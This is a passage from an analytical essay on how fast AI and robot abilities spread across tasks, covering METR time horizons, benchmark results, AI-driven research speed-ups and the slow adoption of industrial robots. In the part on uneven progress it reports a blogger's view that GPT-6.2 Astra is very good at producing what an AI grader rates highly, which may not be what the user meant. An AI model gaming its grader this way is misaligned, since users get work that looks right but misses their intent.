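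These collections are a tiny fraction of the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's comparison with language models. Even Qwen's comes to only a little over four years. They already produce measurable transfer, which suggests that robots can share skills long before anyone closes the gap, but this doesn't show that robots can become reliable without more data.

Companies are collecting data faster anyway. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that people around the world use to send in videos of themselves doing everyday tasks. It has about 44,000 active users a week and takes in 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Figure would receive 43,000 hours a day, more than Qwen's entire collection, and about 1,800 years of video every year. Variety grows more slowly than volume. Each 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks and 116 different places, many of which presumably recur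 in the next 1,000.

The first convincing demonstration that data from one robot could be used to teach another a simple skill came in 2023, and the first for a job as delicate as folding a shirt came in April 2026. Regular service has begun only for narrow jobs such as folding towels or packing parcels, sometimes using a general model with further training for the job. No company has yet reported a regular service in which one model does many unrelated jobs without an operator at hand.

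## Computer-based tasks, where spread has been faster

A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, but programs did not reach that level at Go until 2016, or at poker until 2017 to 2019. Engineers built a separate system for each game. A single language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text, can now repair a program, answer a chemistry question and fill in a web form, and the next version is usually better at all three. Developers of general robot models hope for something similar. Computer tasks therefore give some idea of how fast abilities could spread if friction, wear and missing data did not slow progress.

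### Measuring tasks by human working time

Comparing such different tasks requires a common measure of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, proposed using the time a skilled person needs to complete each task. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The first version of this measure used 170 software and research tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours.

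METR has a model attempt each task several times and records how often it succeeds. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% for the shortest tasks to near zero for the longest. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ˢ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *s* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR's average slope corresponds to an *s* of about 0.87. At that slope, a model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, and 99% of the time only on tasks about 200 times shorter. A model with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks that take a person 18 seconds. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, did a similar calculation and also got less than a minute. METR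 has too few very short tasks to check this directly.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models typically finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

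The curve can also fit the data badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Kwa and colleagues published, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but it succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

### Nine benchmarks and a car

The original tasks all came from software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and to Tesla's driver-assistance system. On software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that were doubling every two to six months. METR found no area, among those it examined, where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

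Models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing as a person does, but they were growing at a similar rate. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, or about two years at four months each, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. Part of the problem was inaccurate mouse clicks, which occurred in more than 75% of the 550 failures analyzed for OSWorld, the main benchmark for screen use. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

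METR had to treat driving differently. Its figures came from a website that collects how far Tesla owners travel between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes over. METR converted miles into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at random, on average once every *m* minutes, half of all drives will have failed after

*m* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69*m*.

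A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes. The horizon was doubling only about every 20 months, the pace used earlier to estimate how long driverless taxis might need to become more reliable. The data are weak, since owners may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to include it.

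Screen use was far behind software but improving as fast, so it could reach software's 2025 level in about two years. Driving was improving more slowly, so it fell further behind every month. This difference matters for any forecast because, in 40 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows fourfold. The difference is partly due to what counts as failure. A model writing software can notice and fix a mistake before it hands in the result, but a drive counts as a failure after a single disengagement.

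Progress on different computer tasks also tends to speed up at the same time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on this index became about twice as fast in early 2024, around when METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. Skill transferring from task to task could explain this, but so could shared inputs, because developers train the same model on programming, mathematics and web tasks and use more computing power for all of them. Training a copy of the model without the mathematics would help to separate the two explanations.

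### How far to trust these trends

The main weakness of these benchmarks is their choice of tasks. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. Developers can therefore train a model on similar tasks by reinforcement learning, with the automatic score as the reward. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for abilities that models are about to gain, which would leave out areas where progress is slow. The benchmarks cover hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

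Results from a single area, such as chess, can be misleading. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who worked out that a chess-based measure would have given early-1990s computers time horizons of hours or days. Those computers could do almost nothing else that takes a person an hour.

For some tasks, length is a poor guide to difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Accuracy fell so slowly with length that any horizon calculated from these results would be implausibly long. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it.

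Many of the human times are also guesses. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems to estimate how long one mathematics benchmark takes people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much such uncertainty matters for METR's own tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

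Some doublings are harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so one might have expected progress to slow afterwards.

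### The record of 2026

Early in 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which updates its measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The new version has 228 tasks, with more than twice as many that take a person at least eight hours. Growth in task length did not slow on the new tasks, and its doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days. METR attributes the difference between the old and new estimates to the new mix of tasks, which lowered its estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones.

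By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* were more cautious, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon stayed close to its earlier trend and at least one METR researcher suspected noise in the 50% figure. In March, METR corrected a statistical setting that had made the strongest models' 50% horizons too long, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

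By May, the models had become too capable for the test. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the test could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 5 of the test's 31 longest tasks had times from people who had done them. A new METR assessment in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

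Other tests show how quickly models improved on tasks that had recently defeated them.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 |
| OSWorld | 42.5%, May 2025 | 75%, March 2026 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated. If success had fallen with task length at the rate METR usually finds, and time horizons had doubled every 89 days, a score of 5% would have risen to just under 50% in fourteen months. So either mathematics improved faster than other computer tasks, or the problems were so similar in difficulty that models became able to solve most of them at about the same time. Epoch also revised the set during those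 fourteen months, which may have contributed.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. On the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher, reaching 100%, on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so a low score can reflect the software around a model as well as the model's own ability.

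OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld, a test of screen use, slightly above the 72% that people had managed. Ho had expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. With METR's adjustment for people's failures, the formula gives a horizon of roughly 2 minutes for the best model of May 2025 and 9 minutes for GPT-5.4. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every four months, as fast as on software tasks. But 9 minutes is still about 80 times shorter than Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on software. The 9-minute estimate is rough and probably too low, because some of the remaining failures may come from faulty tasks. Even so, the two-year lag seems to have persisted at least until the spring of 2026.

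### Why gains reach other tasks so quickly

A developer that improves a language model can release the new version to every customer, for every task, on the same day. Robot companies usually have to collect more data for each machine, and Aurora validates its self-driving trucks one route at a time. Running more copies of a language model takes computing power, but it doesn't require building new robots or mapping a city. A product can therefore go on sale within weeks of a convincing demonstration.

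Training data for computer-based tasks also already existed, whereas nobody had recorded physical details such as how hard to grip a wet glass. People had spent decades publishing programs, proofs, textbooks and answers to one another's questions, and much of that text explains why a solution works.

Computers can also check many of the answers, by running tests on a program or by using a proof checker such as Lean to verify every step of a mathematical proof. *AI #196*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the most famous example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but the checker made it possible to trust the proof. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Automatic checks like this also let a model learn from its own attempts without waiting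 for a person to mark them.

Attempts at computer-based tasks are quick and easy to repeat. METR's full evaluation of a model takes about a thousand runs, which would finish in a day or so if no equipment or task broke. By contrast, the Toyota Research Institute needed people on hand for its 1,800 real robot trials. A failed proof also damages nothing, so a model can make millions of mistakes in training.

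Language models probably benefit from skill, method and input transfer at the same time, which makes breakthroughs spread faster but makes the causes harder to separate than they were for walking robots.

### Why progress stays uneven

Models still do badly on tasks that lack these advantages. Reinforcement learning gets less feedback when nobody can define success, or when results take months to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two examples from METR's November assessment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

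Some of the best evidence about ordinary work comes from OpenAI, which tracks how its researchers use agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work:

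| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which adds that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. So although people regularly use agents for these tasks, many of the tasks haven't reached the stage of a service without a human operator. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Monitoring and launching a training run are parts of the same job, but agents are more than twice as good at one as at the other.

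A curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew much less, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Extending the curves to shorter tasks puts it at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points per month are weak evidence for this extension, but the result agrees with Naam's estimates. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's real work and 9 minutes for Google's, and calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

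Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving at real work. His claim about what AI can do is well supported, though part of the gap comes from the units. METR's times are for people new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert might be up to ten times faster. The messiness of real work would then account for the remaining factor of three or four. His claim about the pace of improvement depends on which success rate is used. The rapid growth at 50% is useful if an employee can quickly check an agent's work, but the slow growth at 80% matters more if an undetected mistake is expensive.

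Outside the AI companies, Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, though two of them led its capabilities index. Ho's explanation for why people still write their own emails probably applies here too. A model can write a good email in seconds, but it lacks context such as what was said at last week's meeting and which offers the sender would accept.

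Sometimes a model is very good at one part of a task and poor at another. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. If he is right, training on automatic scores can widen the gap between tasks with a clear answer and tasks without one.

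### From mathematics to AI research

On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for AI progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and the speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

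The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because parts of AI research have the same advantages as mathematics. A computer can measure whether new code runs faster, or how well a newly trained model predicts text that wasn't in its training data, so agents can try many ideas without anyone checking the results by hand. Agents that got better at AI research would also build better models, and so better agents, while getting better at proving theorems has no such direct effect.

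*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions from eleven weeks of examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

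Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam mentions the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain.

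Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if it were accurate, it would be compatible with the company moving only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work 12 times and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 12).

The overall speed-up is 2 when *p* is about 55%. Making AI infinitely fast at that 55% of the work would raise the speed-up only to 2.2. For a much larger speed-up, AI has to take over the remaining work, which likely includes choosing research directions and judging whether a surprising result is real. Experiments also take time to run, however quickly an agent writes the code.

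The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Mowshowitz's view is closer to Patel's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

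Progress in mathematics is strong evidence that models can quickly become capable across a whole field once they can practice on problems with checkable answers. It is weaker evidence about the parts of AI research that lack such answers. METR's evaluation-design task, on which the models had a success rate of zero in November 2026, tests those parts more directly than proving another famous theorem would.

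## Industrial robots: from car plants to other industries

Factory robots have spread much more slowly than language models. They have worked well at some jobs since the 1960s, so their history shows how long a technology can take to spread once it works.

### Sixty years of new jobs

The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. It lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine, a dangerous job in which every part appeared in the same place. To program it, a worker moved the arm to each position in turn and pressed a button. A magnetic drum stored the positions, and the arm repeated them until someone recorded new ones. Because the job needed no judgment, regular service began almost as soon as the robot had been convincingly demonstrated, while other jobs took longer to get from demonstration to regular use.

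| Year | New use | Where | Years after the first Unimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Spot-welding car bodies | General Motors, Ohio | 8 |
| 1969 | Spray painting | Trallfa, Norway | 8 |
| 1974 | Polishing steel pipes | ASEA, Sweden | 13 |
| 1981 | Assembling small products, including electronics | Several Japanese makers | 20 |
| 1992 | Packing pretzels | Demaurex, Switzerland | 31 |

This was method transfer. No skill carried over, because a sequence recorded for welding one car door is useless for the next model or for handling pretzels. Most of the new uses also needed a different machine. A welding robot only has to stop at the right points, but a painting robot has to follow a smooth path, so Trallfa recorded the whole movement of a painter's hand. For assembly, Japanese engineers designed an arm that is stiff vertically but gives a little sideways, which lets a pin slide into a hole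 that is slightly out of line. The packing robot has its heavy motors on a fixed frame above the belt, so the moving parts are light and fast.

Even car plants are only partly automated. Robots do most of the welding and painting, but people still do most of the final assembly, which involves flexible cables, seals and trim. Tesla tried to automate more of this work for its Model 3, then removed some machines in 2018, including one that could not reliably pick up fiberglass mats. Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake.

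### Where the robots are

About 3,000 industrial robots were at work worldwide in 1973, and about 66,000 in 1983. The total has now reached 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). That is more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The federation, which represents the industry, estimates this total from sales and an assumed service life.

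Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from China, which installed 354,000, about 59,000 more than the year before. Installations in the rest of the world grew only about 1%, rising in the United States and India but falling in Japan, Germany and Italy. The International Federation of Robotics expects 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029, an average growth of about 7.5% a year.

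The next table combines worldwide figures for 2024 from *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) with figures for China for 2025 from *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (Xinhua, 2026).

| Industry | World, 2024 | Share | China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 128,899 | 24% | 96,400 | 27% |
| Cars | 126,088 | 23% | 78,900 | 22% |
| Metal and machinery | 88,777 | 16% | 78,700 | 22% |
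| Plastics and chemicals | 26,491 | 5% | | |
| Food and drink | 20,792 | 4% | | |

Another 14% of the worldwide total went to other industries, and for the remaining 14% the customer's industry is unknown. Electronics and cars have swapped first place several times in recent years. The car industry no longer dominates, but three industries still take almost two-thirds of new robots more than sixty years after the first Unimate.

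Food companies started with few robots but are catching up with other industries. Their worldwide robot installations rose by 42% in 2024. In the United States, their installations rose by 30% in 2025 to about 3,000, roughly the same number as in electronics or in metal and machinery, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

Robot use also varies widely between countries. South Korea has 1,066 robots per 10,000 factory workers, the United States 323, China 193 and the world as a whole 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). That is about one robot for every nine factory workers in South Korea and one for every 66 worldwide.

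### Most firms have none

Counts of robots don't show how few firms use them. In the US Census Bureau's survey for 2022, only 1.3% of firms used robots in production, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought* in the newsletter *The Body Problem*. About 71% said robots did not apply to their business, which is reasonable for some, such as dentists. But even among manufacturers, only 8.3% used robots, while about 30% used specialized equipment and a similar share used specialized software.

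The share of firms using robots doesn't seem to be growing. In an earlier round of the survey, covering 2016 to 2018, low, moderate and high users together made up 1.8% of firms, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*. This probably doesn't show a decline, since another 4.3% of firms didn't know whether they used robots.

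Europe shows the same pattern. Eurofound's *Automation, AI and the future of work* reports that the share of EU enterprises with robots fell from 6.7% in 2018 to 6.3% in 2022, even though installations rose, because most of the new robots went to firms that already had some. It also reports that more than 16% of European manufacturers use industrial robots. The European survey leaves out the smallest firms, so its shares look higher than the American ones.

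In the American data, whether a plant has robots depends most on its size. Robots are present in 1.6% of plants with up to five workers and in 41% of those with a thousand or more. Overall, 6.4% of plants have robots, and those plants employ a quarter of all factory workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* explains that a plant counts as having robots if it has even one active robot, or bought or spent money on one that year, so its employees don't necessarily work near a robot.

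Small firms may use fewer robots because less of their work suits them. *The Robots Nobody Bought* tests this by leaving out firms that called robots inapplicable. Among the rest, about 19% of the smallest firms used robots, compared with 79% of the largest. For software, the figures were 78% and 92%. The test is imperfect because a small firm may call robots inapplicable when it means unaffordable, and the figures for the largest firms rest on few answers. Still, the gap between small and large firms is much wider for robots than for software. That difference is too large to dismiss, and the most likely reason for it is the cost of fitting a robot to a particular job.

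### What a robot costs besides the robot

A robot arm comes without a gripper or a program for its task. Someone has to design a gripper for the product and a fixture, which is a frame that holds each part in exactly the same position. An engineer then programs the movements and tests what happens when a part is missing or crooked. A fast arm can kill a person, so most installations need a fence or light curtain that stops the robot when someone enters. The firm may also have to move other machines, change how parts arrive and retrain its staff.

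Specialist companies called integrators do much of this work. Müller says they are "quite often the bottleneck", especially for small and medium-sized firms, which rarely have their own experts in machine vision or process design.

An industrial robot arm is fairly cheap. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, they cost about $31,000 each on average. The federation used to estimate that complete systems, including software, other equipment and engineering, cost about three times as much as the robots alone.

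A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose the arm costs $31,000, and the safety barrier, base and installation another $30,000. The gripper, fixture, programming and testing cost $32,000 for each different product. A worker costs $30 an hour and handles one part a minute, or 50 cents a part. The robot's power, maintenance and supervision come to 10 cents a part, so it saves 40 cents. Ignoring interest and breakdowns,

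payback time = equipment cost ÷ (parts per year × saving per part − new products per year × setup cost per product).

One factory makes 250,000 identical brackets a year for several years. Because it pays for setup only once, it spends a total of $93,000 on the robot. The robot saves $100,000 a year, so the factory recovers its money in about 11 months.

A second factory also makes 250,000 parts a year, but in 25 batches of 10,000, each with a new design. It saves the same $100,000 on labor but spends $800,000 on setup, so it loses $700,000 a year. Even if the robot arm were free, the loss would barely change. If wages doubled, the saving on each batch would be $9,000, still far below the $32,000 setup cost. At the original wage, the factory would have to make 80,000 parts of one design to cover that design's setup cost.

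Real firms with short runs can do better than this, because they can choose products that customers reorder and use adjustable fixtures. The example also suggests that cheaper hardware will mostly help firms whose products already suit robots. Hardware has become cheaper. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) lists cameras and motion sensors from smartphones, motors and batteries from electric scooters, and $3 household-appliance processors that outperform the main processors of robots from 15 years earlier. This is input transfer on a large scale, but firms still have to design fixtures.

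### Rebuilding the warehouse

Kiva, whose carts carry whole shelves to human pickers, avoided most of the setup cost by changing the building. Its carts steer by reading barcodes stuck to the floor. Every shelf has the same base, so a cart can slide underneath and lift it, and a central computer plans all the routes. People stay out of the area where the carts run. The carts need very little perception, so they could work in 2006, when general navigation among people was still much harder.

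Retailers such as Staples used Kiva's system before Amazon bought the company in 2012 for $775 million. Amazon had about 15,000 of Kiva's carts by late 2014, and its robots of all kinds passed one million in mid-2025. Most of those are mobile robots descended from Kiva's, so the two counts are roughly comparable. They imply that the fleet doubled roughly every 21 months for a decade, close to the recent pace of Waymo's taxis. Amazon could expand the fleet this fast because it paid for the design once and then repeated it in one new warehouse after another, like the first factory in the example with its identical brackets.

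Warehouse robots spread more slowly to other companies. Amazon stopped selling the carts to outsiders, and Quiet Logistics, a warehouse operator that had depended on them, started Locus Robotics to make its own robots. Locus's robots travel among workers and ordinary shelves, so a customer doesn't have to empty its building first. They save less labor than Kiva's system in some respects, since people still have to walk to the shelves, but they are much easier to install.

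### A humanoid at BMW

Makers of humanoid robots hope their machines will fit into workplaces designed for people, so that nothing has to be rebuilt. The best-known test was Figure's ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which ended in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. It handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour.

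The robot did useful work for 1,250 hours over ten months, which is much longer than a typical demonstration but only about 31 weeks of full-time work for one person. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. At 72 parts an hour, a robot that only just met this target would misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift.

BMW also had to add safety barriers and extend its wireless network, but it could keep the existing racks and welding fixtures. The pilot suggests that a humanoid can save part of the integration cost, mainly the cost of redesigning the line. It doesn't show that a humanoid is the cheapest choice, because neither company gave a cost for comparison, and ordinary robot arms have loaded sheet metal for decades where parts arrive in a fixed position.

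Humanoids remain rare in industry. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, around one for every 86 industrial robots, according to *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026) on the Bulgarian site Таралеж. Some of these humanoids only collect training data, and carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten.

### Brooks's four time scales

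In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that people forecast badly because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

In the first process, research, a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Brooks counts about sixty years from the first neural network models that resemble today's to large language models. After such a success, researchers often rush in and make major improvements every six months or so. The second process, hype, is much faster. In mid-2025 Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement was about them.

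The third process is deployment at scale, which takes a well-engineered product to mass adoption. Brooks estimates that this takes 20 years or more for software, even though copying it costs nothing, because firms wait to see how others fare or don't want to change how they work. Hardware takes longer because companies also have to build supply chains and support customers. The last process is reshaping the economy, as electrification and container shipping did. He thinks this takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

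Laboratory research can change every six months, but customers adopt new technology more slowly. Fewer than one in ten American manufacturers used industrial robots in 2022, 61 years after the first one started work.

Brooks's software example is weaker. He notes that the operating system Linux appeared in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. But Microsoft was Linux's main competitor, and Linux already ran a large share of the world's web servers by about 2000. Linux took about ten or twenty years to reach mass adoption, depending on which event counts. Brooks supports his time scales with examples rather than a measurement across many technologies, so he could have unintentionally chosen slow ones.

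### Measured lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about 15 years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet. For technologies invented a decade later, the lag was about 4.3 years shorter.

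Comin and Hobijn estimate when a technology arrives in a country, while Brooks is talking about mass use, so their results only appear to support him on the average and contradict him on the trend. Industrial robots had reached Japan by 1969, when Kawasaki built its first Unimate under license, only eight years after the New Jersey plant installed one. Robots spread quickly by that measure, but their spread within each country was slow.

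In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries with shorter and shorter delays after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. A technology's faster arrival in a country is therefore poor evidence that it will soon be widely used there.

Factory electrification shows how the need to rearrange a workplace can delay the later stage. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920, nearly forty years after the first central power stations opened. At first, owners often replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the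 flow of work, but many waited to do this until they needed a new building anyway.

### Why the next spread might be faster

China is the best evidence that robots can now spread quickly within a country. Müller reports that its stock of industrial robots passed two million after growing by 21% a year from 2019 to 2024, a rate that doubles the stock every 3.6 years. A large share of the world's new factories are in China, so many firms there could plan for robots from the start. The federation also credits a national robotics strategy.

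The rapid spread of AI software is a second reason to doubt Brooks's 20 years. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025) cites a Stanford report in which 78% of organizations said they used AI in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier. But an organization counts as a user even if it has changed little about how it works, and Brooks would probably say that such firms have tried the software but not yet rebuilt their business around it. In the bureau's own survey, firms that adopted robots had done so at a steady pace between 2016 and 2022, with no sign of a similar jump.

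More importantly, a general robot might remove much of the integration cost. If one model could handle a new part after a short instruction, as π0.7 can with some household jobs, a firm wouldn't need a programmer for each product. A robot that corrects its own grip might also need no special fixture. Suppose this cut the setup cost in the example from $32,000 to $2,000. The second factory would then gain $50,000 a year, and its $61,000 of equipment would pay for itself in about 15 months.

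But that assumes the general robot is as reliable as the one with a fixture. If it fails on 10% of parts, and a worker takes three minutes to correct each failure, failures add an average of 15 cents to the cost of each part. The yearly gain falls to $12,500 and the payback time rises to almost five years. At a failure rate of 1%, payback takes about 16 months.

Companies have tried to eliminate integration before. Brooks co-founded Rethink Robotics, whose robot Baxter went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000. Baxter needed no cage, and a worker could teach it a job by moving its arms. It was too slow and imprecise for many factory tasks, and the company closed in 2018. Universal Robots did much better with collaborative robots, or cobots, arms that can often work next to people without a fence. After about 15 years on the market, cobots made up roughly a tenth of yearly installations. The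 International Federation of Robotics' *Editorial WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), which the robot maker FANUC sponsored, calls them a gateway to wider automation. Cobots have reduced the cost of barriers and programming, but they still need grippers and a steady supply of parts in known positions.

General models reduce the programming work more directly. In the Toyota Research Institute's trials, they needed a third to a fifth as much data as single-task models to learn a new task. If the whole $32,000 setup cost fell in the same proportion, setting up each new product would cost between $6,400 and $10,700. That assumption is generous, because better data doesn't make fixtures and grippers cheaper. The shortest run worth automating would then drop from 80,000 parts to between 16,000 and 27,000. Many medium-sized orders would qualify, but the second factory's batches of 10,000 would still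 be too small.

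## Forecasts that relied on spread, and how they fared

A firm waiting for a general robot has to guess how soon abilities shown in a laboratory will reach its products. Forecasters have made the same kind of guess about whole economies, usually without saying what they assumed about transfer. Several of their forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

### 47% of jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

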